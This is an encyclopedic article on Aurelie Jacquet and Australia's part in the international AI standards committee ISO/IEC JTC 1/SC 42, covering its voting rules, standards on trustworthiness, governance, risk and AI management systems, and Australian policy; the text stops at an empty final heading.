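# Aurelie Jacquet and Australia's delegation to the international AI standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

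## How countries write AI standards together, and how Australia joined (2017–2020)

Aurelie Jacquet is a consultant on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) who has chaired Australia's national committee on AI standards. That committee works out the position Australia takes in SC 42, the international committee in which countries write AI standards together. SC 42, whose full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1. JTC 1 is the joint technical committee for information technology of two standards bodies in Geneva, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). The members of ISO and IEC are national organisations, which the rules call national bodies. Australia's is Standards Australia, a not-for-profit organisation outside government.

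A standard is a document of specifications, procedures or guidelines meant to make products, services and systems safe and consistent. Standards Australia's *Developing Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a discussion paper for public comment, stresses that standards are voluntary. When one does become binding in Australia, it is often because a law refers to it. The paper places standards at several points on a scale from no government action to legislation, and a standard can move along this scale without any change to its text. Firms that adopt a standard by choice are regulating themselves. If the government endorses the same standard, the paper calls the result quasi-regulation, and if a regulation cites it, co-regulation. The paper also suggests that a standard might help people judge whether a company acted reasonably or negligently, so the wording can matter a good deal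 to firms that had no part in drafting it.

### SC 42 and its members

JTC 1 created SC 42 in 2017 by a resolution at its plenary in Vladivostok. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the same resolution made Wael William Diab of the United States chair of SC 42, and the American standards institute, ANSI, supplied the committee manager. SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. The delegates set up one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups, and took over JTC 1's programme on big data. They also asked ISO's management board to lift an exclusion that kept "societal concerns" out of SC 42's work, and a year later SC 42 approved a project on those concerns.

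In October 2018, in Sunnyvale, California, SC 42 added working groups on big data, trustworthiness and use cases. In April 2019, in Dublin, it added one on computational approaches, and a joint group with another subcommittee began meeting on AI governance. The working groups draft the standards. The national delegations meet at the plenary, which was held twice a year in this period, to decide which projects to start and which group should take them on.

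A country can join SC 42 as a participating member or an observing member. Participating members must vote on every formal question, and each has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. They must also contribute to meetings. A participating member that misses a required ballot and does not respond to a reminder within four weeks becomes an observer. Observing members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members, with six standards published and 22 in development.

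### From proposal to publication

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure. The current edition took effect on 5 October 2026. It replaced a supplement that had applied only to JTC 1 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *2026 Q2 Newsletter*, 2026). SC 42 wrote its early standards under older editions, so some of the deadlines below are newer than those standards. The voting thresholds are not among the twenty main changes that ISO (2026) listed in a letter to its members.

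A project starts with a proposal, typically from a national body, which names a project leader and supplies a first draft or an outline. The participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must also promise to provide experts, which helps prevent the committee from approving work that nobody intends to do.

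The project then goes to a working group, whose experts write a working draft and revise it until they agree. SC 42 circulates the result to its members as a committee draft, usually for eight weeks. National bodies don't vote at this point, but they send written comments, and the committee has to respond to all of them. This is a country's main opportunity to change the technical content. The Directives urge countries to comment early, because a delegation that first hears a substantial objection at a meeting cannot consult anyone at home.

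The committee draft may go through several rounds, until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus. Consensus here means "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must include an attempt to take every party's views into account and reconcile them, but agreement need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, though they need not succeed. A country that still objects can appeal but has no veto. If the chair is in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may settle the matter. Because so much depends on the chair's judgement, the rules require the chair to give up any national position and bar the chair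 from serving as a country's delegate.

After consensus, the enquiry draft goes to every national body, including those that never joined SC 42, for a 12-week vote. A country cannot vote yes on condition that its amendments are accepted. If it finds the text unacceptable, it must vote no and give technical reasons. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise, a final draft goes to a six-week vote. Its technical content is fixed by then, and ISO and IEC keep any further comments for the next revision.

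Under the 2026 rules, a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months lapses automatically unless it gets a single extension of up to a year. SC 42 planned its early projects to take about three years. For ISO/IEC 38507, on the governance of AI in organisations, the Dublin plenary of April 2019 set target dates of April 2020 for the committee draft, November 2020 for the enquiry draft, August 2021 for the final draft and November 2021 for publication. The standard was published in 2022.

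Technical reports, which contain information but no requirements, take a shorter route to publication. They need approval from only a simple majority of the participating members that vote. Seven of the twelve SC 42 projects that Standards Australia listed in its 2019 paper were technical reports.

### Counting the votes

The enquiry draft and the final draft each pass if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

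Suppose that only participating members vote on a draft, with 21 for and 9 against. The draft passes the two-thirds test with 70% in favour, but it fails because the 30% against is over the limit for negative votes.

| Participating members | Other national bodies | Participating votes in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 for, 9 against | None vote | 70% | 30% | Fails |
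| 21 for, 7 against, 2 abstain | None vote | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| 21 for, 9 against | 6 for | 70% | 25% | Passes |
| 19 for, 11 against | 20 for | 63% | 22% | Fails |

When only participating members vote, the one-quarter limit is stricter, so any draft that meets it also passes the two-thirds test. The two-thirds test matters in a case like the last row, where votes from countries outside the committee would otherwise carry a draft that too many participating members had rejected. Talking to opponents can help a chair because, in the second row, the draft would pass if two of the nine abstained. It would also pass if two of them voted no without technical comments.

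In a ballot of 30 countries, it takes eight votes against to stop a standard, so no country can stop one alone. A country that wants particular wording has to get it agreed earlier, in the working group or in comments on a committee draft.

### Who speaks for a country

Each national body organises its own participation. Standards Australia uses a mirror committee, a national committee that follows the international one and decides the country's position. For SC 42 this is IT-043, whose chair leads the discussion of Australia's position. Its members include the Consumers' Federation of Australia, according to the federation's *Artificial intelligence*. Standards Australia and the committee together endorse the people who represent Australia abroad, according to Standards Australia's *International Engagement*.

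At the plenary the person who matters is the head of delegation. Only the head, or someone the head has formally designated, can cast the country's vote there. (Ballots on drafts take place by correspondence, and in those the national body votes.)

Experts in working groups, by contrast, act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent the national body that appointed them. An Australian expert could argue for a clause in a working group and later see Australia vote against the draft that contains it. In practice, experts are less independent than this suggests, because the Directives advise them to keep their national body informed.

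A project editor maintains the text of a draft, makes the changes the group has agreed and must set any national position aside. ISO's 2026 letter describes the role as new and optional, though SC 42 has appointed editors by name since 2018. Editors get no extra vote, but they handle every sentence of a standard, and editing is one of the few kinds of involvement that leave a public record. In October 2019 SC 42 reappointed 13 project editors from nine countries. None of them was Australian, and neither was anyone on the October 2020 list.

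Jacquet's best-documented role is chair of the mirror committee. Standards Australia's *Standards and Artificial Intelligence in the APEC Region* (2023) gives her that title in December 2023, and Standards Australia used it again in 2025, the year Sydney hosted an SC 42 plenary. The date of her appointment is unclear. She is also called head of Australia's delegation, but the evidence for that role is weaker. An undated biography on the technology site 6GWorld calls her chair of the committee "representing Australia" in international AI standards, a phrase that could easily lead readers to confuse the two posts. They are separate, since each member country designates its own head of delegation for committee meetings. Whether Jacquet still holds either post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

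Jacquet worked in law before standards, first in litigation and then in compliance for algorithmic trading, in which software places orders on financial markets under preset rules. She turned to AI ethics in about 2016. A speaker biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* describes her as an independent consultant to some of Australia's largest listed companies, mainly in financial services. It also lists her as a principal research consultant on responsible AI at Data61, the data and digital arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. She has also worked on an ethics certification programme at the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes its own standards.

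### Australia's entry, and the case for taking part

Jacquet said in 2025 that the national committee had shaped international AI standards "since the very beginning of this work", and dated the experts' collaboration with other countries from 2017. According to the 2019 discussion paper, however, Standards Australia formed the mirror committee in late 2018, at the request of stakeholders, to give Australia a voice and a vote in SC 42. Individual Australians may well have been involved sooner, but the committee itself cannot have been at work in 2017. By the time it was formed, SC 42 had its first structure and had met in Beijing more than six months earlier. The committee still joined early, before SC 42 had published most of its first standards. By October 2019, SC 42 had tentatively scheduled a plenary in Sydney for April 2022, but the pandemic moved that meeting online.

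In the May 2018 federal budget, the Australian Government announced a four-year funding package for AI that included three reports under the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science. Data61 was to write an ethics framework and a technology roadmap, and Standards Australia was to write a roadmap for AI standards. Standards Australia issued the discussion paper in June 2019 as a first stage and held roundtables in six cities that winter. It planned to finish the roadmap in September.

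The paper's main argument was that Australia should be a "maker" of AI standards as well as a "taker". Australia buys much of its AI from abroad, so standards agreed elsewhere will shape the products Australians use whether or not Australia helps write those standards. Work in SC 42 had only just begun, so a country that joined at once could still influence the basic documents. The paper also noted that most governments, with the exception of China, had been slow to think about AI standards.

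Standards Australia (2020) released its *Artificial Intelligence Standards Roadmap*, commissioned by the industry department, by then the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, on 12 March 2020. The reporter Denham Sadler quoted it at length in *An Aussie voice in AI standards*. Standards Australia repeated the case for Australia to be a maker of standards rather than a taker. It also asked the government to nominate experts and to broaden the mirror committee, where agriculture and resources in particular were underrepresented. "It is vital we fill these gaps", it wrote. Both are among Australia's largest export industries, and the discussion paper had used farming as an example of an industry already using AI.

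Other recommendations covered closer cooperation with leading countries and "responsible AI", in which the roadmap included diversity and inclusion, fairness and social trust. *Standards Australia publishes AI roadmap* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) reported a plan to harmonise existing privacy standards. The roadmap also supported a management system standard for AI. SC 42 had set up an advisory group on that subject five months earlier.

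Standards Australia was not a neutral judge of whether the country needed more standards work, and the argument about makers and takers is weaker than it may seem. Australia imports AI, so it has good reason to care what the standards require, but that does not show that Australian participation would change them. SC 42's rules give Australia one vote, the same as the United States or China, and the experts who turn up to do the drafting settle most of the wording before anyone votes. This suggests that the most practical part of the roadmap was its request for more experts from more industries.

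The consultation also gave some idea of what Australians wanted from the work. Standards Australia reported in a post about the launch, *AI* (2020), that the public wanted assurance that somebody was governing AI properly, while businesses were asking for "building blocks, such as risk management tools".

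## The standards on trustworthiness, governance and risk (2020–2023)

SC 42 published its guidance on AI risk management in February 2023, almost three years after Standards Australia reported that businesses were asking for such tools. Technical reports on trustworthiness (ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020) and bias (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) came first, followed by a standard on what boards must oversee (ISO/IEC 38507, 2022). A company can't be certified against any of these four documents, because the technical reports only give information and the two standards consist almost entirely of recommendations. ISO/IEC 42001 later set requirements that an auditor can check.

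### Trustworthiness and bias

TR 24028 surveys what makes an AI system trustworthy. According to the summary in the iTeh standards catalogue, it covers ways to establish trust, including transparency and explainability, the ability to give people understandable reasons for a system's output. The report also describes common engineering mistakes and threats, but it sets no levels of trustworthiness, so developers cannot use it alone to determine whether a particular system is good enough.

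TR 24027 covers bias in AI systems and in decisions that people make with their help. It describes ways to measure and address bias at every stage, from collecting data to using the finished system. Some bias is acceptable, since a loan-scoring model has to treat applicants with good and bad repayment records differently. The concern is with unwanted bias, such as a difference in treatment that has nothing to do with repayment.

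A bank could measure it by comparing approval rates for two groups of applicants, or by comparing how often its model refuses people in each group who would have repaid. A model may do well on one measure and badly on the other, so someone has to choose which matters more for the decision at hand.

Standards Australia's *Artificial Intelligence standard to help industries mitigate bias in AI systems* (2023), which announced the Australian edition, wrongly says the document contains "requirements". In the same announcement, Jacquet described it more accurately as guidance on managing bias and using metrics to assess it. She thought it would help organisations apply the fairness principle, one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles.

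### What boards have to oversee

ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), is for an organisation's governing body, which in a company is the board of directors. Its central point is that the board remains accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions made through AI, and cannot delegate that accountability. A bank's board can let managers choose a loan-scoring model, but it is still accountable for bad loans made using that model. Directors who fail to take enough care can be penalised or removed from the board.

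Boards already oversee other information technology, so the standard explains why AI needs extra attention. AI systems can automate decisions, and they can work from patterns in data instead of programmed rules. Some also adapt to new conditions in ways that nobody specified. Controls designed for human staff may therefore fail. In one of the standard's examples, an employee would understand the instruction to "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", but it is too imprecise for an AI system to carry out correctly.

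Under the standard, the board should set policy on the use of AI, check that managers carry it out, evaluate the results and report on them to stakeholders. It should also decide the amount and type of risk the organisation is willing to take, known as its risk appetite, and be ready to change or stop a project. Nearly all of this guidance uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO and IEC standards. An exception is an annex of general governance concepts, which organisations "shall" follow.

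Some boards will need new skills. In 2026, on Miah Hammond-Errey's podcast Technology and Security, Jacquet advised directors to learn the basics of the technology and then question managers as they would on any other subject. She also suggested having one director who specialises in responsible AI. That could help a board keep up, though under 38507 the other directors would remain just as accountable.

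### How the risk standard works

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts ISO 31000, a general standard that organisations use for every kind of risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk can turn out well or badly. Many safety standards use the word only for possible harm, and ISO/IEC 23894 notes that the difference often causes confusion. SC 42 works with both meanings. Diab (2024), in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, lists separate projects for managing an organisation's risks and for product safety.

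The AI standard follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice where AI raises new issues. Elsewhere it refers readers to ISO 31000, so a company needs both documents. The advice covers principles, a framework for building risk management into the organisation, and the process for handling particular risks.

Three of the eight principles carry over with no specific guidance for AI, including the principle that risk management should be part of all the organisation's activities. The other five have additions for AI. Organisations should consult the people a system affects, who can help define what counts as fair and say where a human should oversee decisions. Organisations should also track how a system is used after its release, and take into account that past experience with a new technology may be limited. They should look at how a system interacts with existing social patterns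 and learn from newly discovered risks.

The remaining principle is that risk management should be "dynamic", which in ISO 31000 means responding to changes in good time. ISO and IEC consider this particularly important for AI because some systems continue to learn while in use, and because customers' expectations and the law can change quickly.

Under the framework, top management should provide specialist resources and consider making a public commitment to managing AI risk. Organisations should also look at their surroundings, including their contracts. For example, a system that continues to learn might stop meeting a guarantee that the company gave a customer at the time of sale.

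### The process, with a loan-scoring example

The organisation first decides what to examine and which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against its criteria and treats those that need it. Monitoring and consultation continue throughout, and the organisation records the results.

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a personal loan. All the numbers here are invented. The bank approves 2,000 loans a quarter, and the model predicts that 3% of the borrowers, or 60 people, will fall at least 60 days behind on their payments within six months.

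The bank accepts an error of one percentage point either way, so the actual rate may be between 2% and 4%, or 40 to 80 borrowers. Chance alone would typically move the count by about eight, so a much narrower range would cause false alarms. The bank sets a lower limit because an unusually low rate could mean that the model is refusing people who would have repaid.

During risk identification, the bank looks for sources of risk, the events they could lead to and the consequences. The standard's annexes help with this. Their headings, reproduced in ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, include 11 objectives that AI can affect, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and seven sources of risk, such as the level of automation and machine learning itself. The bank notices that its training data contain few self-employed people. If their incomes fell, the model might not detect the danger. The bank would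 lose money, and some customers would have debts they couldn't pay.

**Analysis.** Next the bank estimates how likely this is and how much it would matter. If each borrower who falls behind costs it $8,000 on average, the predicted 60 would cost $480,000 a quarter, and 80 would cost $640,000.

**Evaluation.** The bank compares these estimates with its criteria. The predicted rate is within the accepted range, so it decides to go ahead.

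Under ISO 31000, an organisation can treat a risk by giving up the activity that creates it, removing its source, making it less likely or less harmful, sharing it (through insurance, for example), or knowingly keeping it. The bank keeps the risk for now and relies on monitoring.

**Monitoring.** The bank follows each quarter's loans for six months.

| Loans made in | Loans approved | Borrowers 60 days behind | Rate | Accepted range (2–4%) |
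|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 2,000 | 62 | 3.1% | Inside |
| Quarter 2 | 2,000 | 74 | 3.7% | Inside |
| Quarter 3 | 2,000 | 96 | 4.8% | Outside |
| Quarter 4 | 2,000 | 102 | 5.1% | Outside |
| Quarter 5 | 2,000 | 98 | 4.9% | Outside |
| Quarter 6, after the change | 1,800 | 56 | 3.1% | Inside |

The figure for quarter 3 is far too high to be due to chance. The bank investigates and finds that 400 of those loans went to self-employed people, 48 of whom (12%) fell behind. The rate among the other 1,600 borrowers was still 3%. So from quarter 6, a loan officer reviews every self-employed applicant the model approves. The officers approve 200 of these applicants instead of 400, only eight fall behind, and the overall rate returns to the accepted range.

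If the applicants in quarter 6 resembled those in quarter 3, the new control avoided 40 bad loans, worth $320,000, but also turned away 160 people who would have kept up their payments. The table doesn't show these people. ISO and IEC include risks to individuals and society as well as to the organisation, so the bank should return to the identification step and check whether the officers are refusing some groups unfairly. The measures in TR 24027 can help with that check.

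### Jacquet's "dynamic risk management"

The example follows what Jacquet (2024) calls "dynamic risk management" in *Implementing GenAI responsibly*. Her slides describe it as keeping AI systems "on a tight leash". An organisation identifies the acceptable range of variation in a system's performance, monitors the system and adapts the controls as needed. The term "dynamic risk management" also appears in 23894, where it covers changes in the law and in customers' expectations too. Jacquet's version is narrower but easier to act on, because it gives the organisation a defined range to measure performance against.

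She traces her emphasis on monitoring to her work in algorithmic trading around the time of the global financial crisis. She recalled on *Technology and Security* that a firm that didn't monitor how its algorithms behaved in the market could only work out afterwards what had happened. Her advice for AI was to "monitor, monitor, monitor", which she said most organisations had never had to do because they were used to releasing a product and waiting for customer feedback.

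Monitoring is not enough on its own, because an automated system can repeat a mistake many times before anyone corrects it. Jacquet also wants a fail-safe that lets people take an algorithm out of use and replace it with something safer. Traders had a fail-safe of this kind, which they called a red button.

The loan example shows why a fail-safe is useful and where the comparison with trading fails. A bad trade can show up within seconds, but the bank learned about its quarter 3 loans only at the end of quarter 5. By then it had made another 4,000 loans, and 200 of those borrowers would fall behind, 80 more than the model predicted. A fail-safe would have reduced that number only if the bank had also watched for earlier signs, such as missed first payments. It could then have sent self-employed applicants to a loan officer while it investigated.

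Jacquet pointed out that markets keep digital records of who traded what and that regulators can ask a firm to justify a trade, whereas often nobody can see everything that happens when AI agents from different companies interact elsewhere.

### Who drafted the four documents

Most of the people known to have led this work came from other countries. The project leader of 23894 appears to have been Peter Deussen, Microsoft's national standards officer in Germany. Nemko, a testing and certification company, quotes an IEC article that gives him that title, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists him as an editor of standards on AI risk management. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, David Filip convened the SC 42 working group on trustworthiness, which developed the standard. No Australian is known to have held a comparable role.

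Orit Levin of the United States was the editor of TR 24028 in January 2019 (Diab 2019). The editor of TR 24027 is harder to establish, but SC 42's 2019 and 2020 lists of editors, issued while that report was in preparation, included no Australians.

In 2023, David Wotton, of Australia's regulator for medicines and medical devices, convened "Working Group 3 – Trustworthiness" of the national mirror committee, IT-043. This national group has the same name and number as the SC 42 group that drafts the international texts. Harm Ellens, an AI adviser with positions at several Melbourne organisations, held an international post. His biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 03 and 04 June* describes him as co-chair of SC 42's trustworthiness group and project editor of a report on AI and environmental sustainability. The biography dates from 2024 and does not show that he was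 co-chair when SC 42 wrote any of these four documents. Standards Australia (2024) gave him its innovation award.

Australia's strongest link is to 38507, though it is indirect. SC 42 wrote that standard with SC 40, the JTC 1 subcommittee for IT governance. Standards Australia provides SC 40's secretariat and chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). In 2021 the chair was Jan Begg, who also chaired Australia's own IT governance committee. In Standards Australia's *Providing guidance in a world of technology* (2021), she said that Australian experts had developed the first edition of ISO/IEC 38500, the general IT governance standard that 38507 builds on.

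Other evidence supports Begg's claim, though she had an interest in making it. The first edition of 38500 was based on an Australian standard, AS 8015. Australians also helped lead the international work that followed. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *WG 6 Corporate Governance of IT* records that JTC 1 set up a study group on IT governance in 2007, with an Australian, Edward Lewis, as its first chair and Standards Australia as its secretariat.

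Drafting the AI standard was the job of the joint group, so none of this means that Australians drafted it. In 2019 the group had a German convenor, Janna Lingenfelder, and a Korean co-convenor, Gyeung-Min Kim. A later list of officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1 pairs Kim with Yonosuke Harada of Japan, who presented the group's work at a workshop in 2022, according to the programme from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2022).

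Australia's adoption of the finished documents is better recorded. It published TR 24027 as SA TR ISO/IEC 24027:2022. Standards Australia's *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations*, an identical adoption of 38507, appeared on 14 October 2022, six months after the original. Adoption shows that a country found a text acceptable, but it is weak evidence of who wrote it.

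On Technology and Security, Jacquet described herself as Australia's head of delegation and said that Australia had "shaped international best practice". She connected this with a standard on the key controls for AI systems but didn't name it, so her remark isn't evidence about any of these four documents in particular.

Votes and comments by country would help show how much Australians contributed to the wording of the four drafts, but they do not appear to be public. In ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), SC 42's chair said that 35 countries had voted on a draft of another standard, but not how each had voted. The committee's October 2024 resolutions (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) do name the countries that objected or abstained, and Australia abstained on one, but these resolutions concern the committee's programme and appointments. Australians may therefore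 have contributed more to the wording than the public record shows.

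## The AI management system standard and its adoption in Australia and Singapore (2023–2026)

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the SC 42 standard against which an independent auditor can certify an organisation. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to control its AI. Standards Australia notes that it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. Both a bank that buys a loan-scoring model and the company that built it can therefore seek certification.

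### What an organisation has to do

The requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, use "shall" where the earlier guidance on governance and risk mostly uses "should". An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation plans how it will assess and treat risks, provides the people and documents it needs, and carries out the plans. It must check the results through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and correct whatever has gone wrong.

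The standard requires two kinds of assessment. A risk assessment covers what could affect the organisation's objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 offers a method for it. An AI system impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. In the loan example, the impact assessment should look for the self-employed people whom the loan officers turned away although they would have repaid.

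The standard largely lets organisations choose how to assess impacts. A companion document, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on when to make an assessment and how to record it. IT-043 adopted this document without changes as Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025).

Harm Ellens, a member of IT-043, answered questions about the new standard at an event described in Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event*. He thought the first step was often the hardest, because listing all the AI in use and deciding the scope of the management system involves a lot of people. The scope also matters to anyone relying on the certificate. If a bank's scope covers fraud detection but not lending, its certificate is no evidence of how it manages its loan model.

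### The annex of controls

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk, under nine headings. The examples in the table apply them to the bank.

| Area | Controls | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Adopt an AI policy and review it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools and skills the model depends on |
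| Impact assessment | 4 | Examine the effects on people it refuses |
| System life cycle | 9 | Test the model, monitor it and keep logs |
| Data | 5 | Check the quality and origin of the training data |
| Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell customers about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep the model to the loans it was designed for |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree with the supplier who is responsible for what |

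An organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls. It works out which ones it needs to address its risks, compares them with the annex in case it has missed any, and adds its own where necessary. It then writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or left out each control.

The controls are general. For data quality, an organisation must set its own requirements and make sure the data meet them, so two certified banks could require very different levels of data quality.

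### How an audit works, and what a certificate means

ISO and IEC write the standard but don't certify anyone. Certification bodies, which are usually private companies, do that. Accreditation bodies, such as JAS-ANZ in Australia and New Zealand, check that the certifiers are competent and impartial.

A first audit has two stages. Auditors first review the documents, including the scope and the statement of applicability, to judge whether the organisation is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation does what its documents describe. The organisation must correct any major failure before it is certified. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year during that time. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

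At the bank, auditors would look for records of the monitoring, the investigation and the new control. The bank has these records, so it might well pass, even though far more borrowers fell behind on repayments than the model had predicted.

The audit would not have prevented this, because the auditors examine how the bank manages the model and don't test the model itself. Their certificate is evidence that the bank can find and correct problems, but it does not establish that any particular AI system is safe, accurate or fair.

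Jacquet described certification more loosely on Technology and Security, saying that "you certify that AI system have the right control in place", after which people can decide whether to use the system. Checking the controls around a system is close to what the auditors do, but they certify the organisation. She was more careful about trust, saying that organisations can take steps to earn it but nobody can guarantee it.

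### The comparison with security certification

Jacquet compares 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001, the management system standard for information security. She points out that buyers routinely ask suppliers whether they comply with 27001, and she wants 42001 to become part of procurement in the same way.

The comparison helps explain how a voluntary standard spreads. A buyer can't inspect every supplier's internal processes, so it accepts an independent audit in place of some of its own checks. Once enough large customers ask for the certificate, suppliers may need it to win business even though no law requires it. A careful buyer would still ask for the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability, and test results for the product it intends to buy.

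The two standards also share a clause structure, so a company can use the same processes for internal audits, document control and corrective action for both. Ellens said that meeting 27001 and ISO 9001, the quality management standard, reduces the work of setting up and maintaining a system under 42001. He said a handbook was being prepared for smaller firms starting from nothing.

Early uptake was modest. Ellens reported that several Australian financial organisations were working towards the standard and that a Canadian bank had tried out certification using a draft. Based on anecdotal evidence, he estimated that a low single-digit percentage of Australian businesses were preparing for it, mainly those that expected to come under American or European rules.

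Some early claims about compliance went too far. Ellens said that the European Union's AI Act mandates adherence to standards like 42001 for high-risk uses. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but not 42001, and European standards bodies began work on a separate standard for that purpose. Standards Australia (2024) said in its adoption announcement that following 42001 would let companies "ensure regulatory compliance". A management system can help a company keep track of its legal duties, but it can't ensure that the company meets them. Ellens also told the audience that legal requirements were a separate matter.

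### Who wrote it, and who adopted it first

Australia's 2020 roadmap supported a management system standard for AI, but SC 42 already had an advisory group on the subject by then. The project editor appears to have been Marta Janczarski of Ireland. Jacquet said on Technology and Security that "we built and shaped" the standard, which is true if "we" means the international committee. Standards Australia said experts from more than 50 countries took part, and did not describe any specific Australian contribution.

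Standards Australia announced the identical adoption, AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on 16 February 2024, about two months after the international edition came out and much faster than it had adopted 38507. Britain's national body, BSI, had already published the standard as BS ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, although Jacquet has said that Australia was the first country to adopt it. Standards Australia's announcement called the standard itself, not Australia's adoption of it, "the first of its kind globally".

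Jacquet also says that Singapore launched its adoption of the standard at a session in February 2025, but both the session and the date remain unconfirmed. If she is right, Singapore followed Australia by a year.

The order makes little practical difference, because a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 whether or not its country has adopted the standard. Adoption makes the text a national standard, which makes it easier for local laws, government guidance and contracts to refer to it.

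### The Sydney plenary

Australia hosted SC 42 in person on 20–24 October 2025, after losing an earlier Sydney meeting to the pandemic. Standards Australia expected more than 180 experts and named four sponsors: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, the convention bureau BESydney and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. SC 42's standards can apply to AI services that Amazon and Microsoft sell. Sponsoring a plenary doesn't give a company a vote, but companies can take part through the experts they employ.

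MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, took part and described some of the progress a month later. Two standards on testing had recently advanced to publication. ISO/IEC 42119-2 covers testing techniques throughout the life of an AI system. ISO/IEC 42119-3 covers methods, including simulation and mathematical proof, for checking whether a system meets its specification (verification) and suits its intended use (validation).

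Two other projects were still in progress. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers benchmarks and the quality of generative AI that responds to prompts. It includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. ISO/IEC 42003 will give guidance on implementing 42001, and MLCommons wants it to treat benchmarking as an activity that continues after release.

These projects address the main weakness of a 42001 certificate as evidence about a product. The management standard makes an organisation responsible for testing its systems, and the 42119 series describes how to test them. MLCommons has an interest in the outcome because both finished testing standards cite its benchmarks as examples.

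ISO, IEC and the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union held an AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025, six weeks after the Sydney meeting. The summit was separate from SC 42's plenaries.

### How SC 42 has grown

The number of published standards rose more than sixfold in under five years.

| Date | Published | In development | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 (ISO) | 6 | 22 | 31 participating, 16 observing |
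| 2024 (Jacquet's slides) | 25 | 31 | 64 "involved" |
| October 2025 (Standards Australia) | 39 | 45 | 50, including Australia |

ISO's figures include updates to existing documents, so 39 publications do not mean 39 separate subjects.

The country figures are harder to compare. They fall from 64 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, but SC 42 is unlikely to have lost 14 countries while growing so rapidly. The 64 countries on Jacquet's slides probably include observing members. Her 2025 figure comes from a remark that Australia's experts had worked with "49 other countries" since 2017, and it may leave out members that did little of the drafting. Neither figure is the number of countries that vote on a given standard.

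National totals also need to be read with care. According to People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), Chinese officials say their country has led work on 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors. That is twice as many as SC 42 had published by October 2025, and fifteen technical standards bodies worked on the sector standards, so the total probably includes a good deal of work outside SC 42.

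### What Australian policy does with the standards

No general Australian law requires a company to follow 42001. Until mid-2026 the government relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains. The guidance consisted of the AI ethics principles (2019), the Voluntary AI Safety Standard (2024) and the Guidance for AI Adoption (2025).

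The Voluntary AI Safety Standard has the clearest connection with SC 42, although it is a government document, not a product of IT-043. In September 2024 the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, told its members that the standard's most important sources were AS ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. A business that followed the government's advice was therefore already using some of the ideas in 42001. This is close to what Standards Australia's 2019 paper called quasi-regulation.

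That month the government also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which might have given 42001 a larger role. By 2025 the government preferred a lighter approach, according to Lander & Rogers' *Australian AI regulation*. The National AI Plan of December 2025 confirmed that the guardrails would not go ahead, which the Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* called a major reversal.

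The government still supports international standards in general terms. In a response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) did not mention 42001, but said it wanted to embed values such as transparency and inclusion in international AI norms and standards, and to reduce friction between them and Australia's own rules.

### The government's "Australian Standards for AI"

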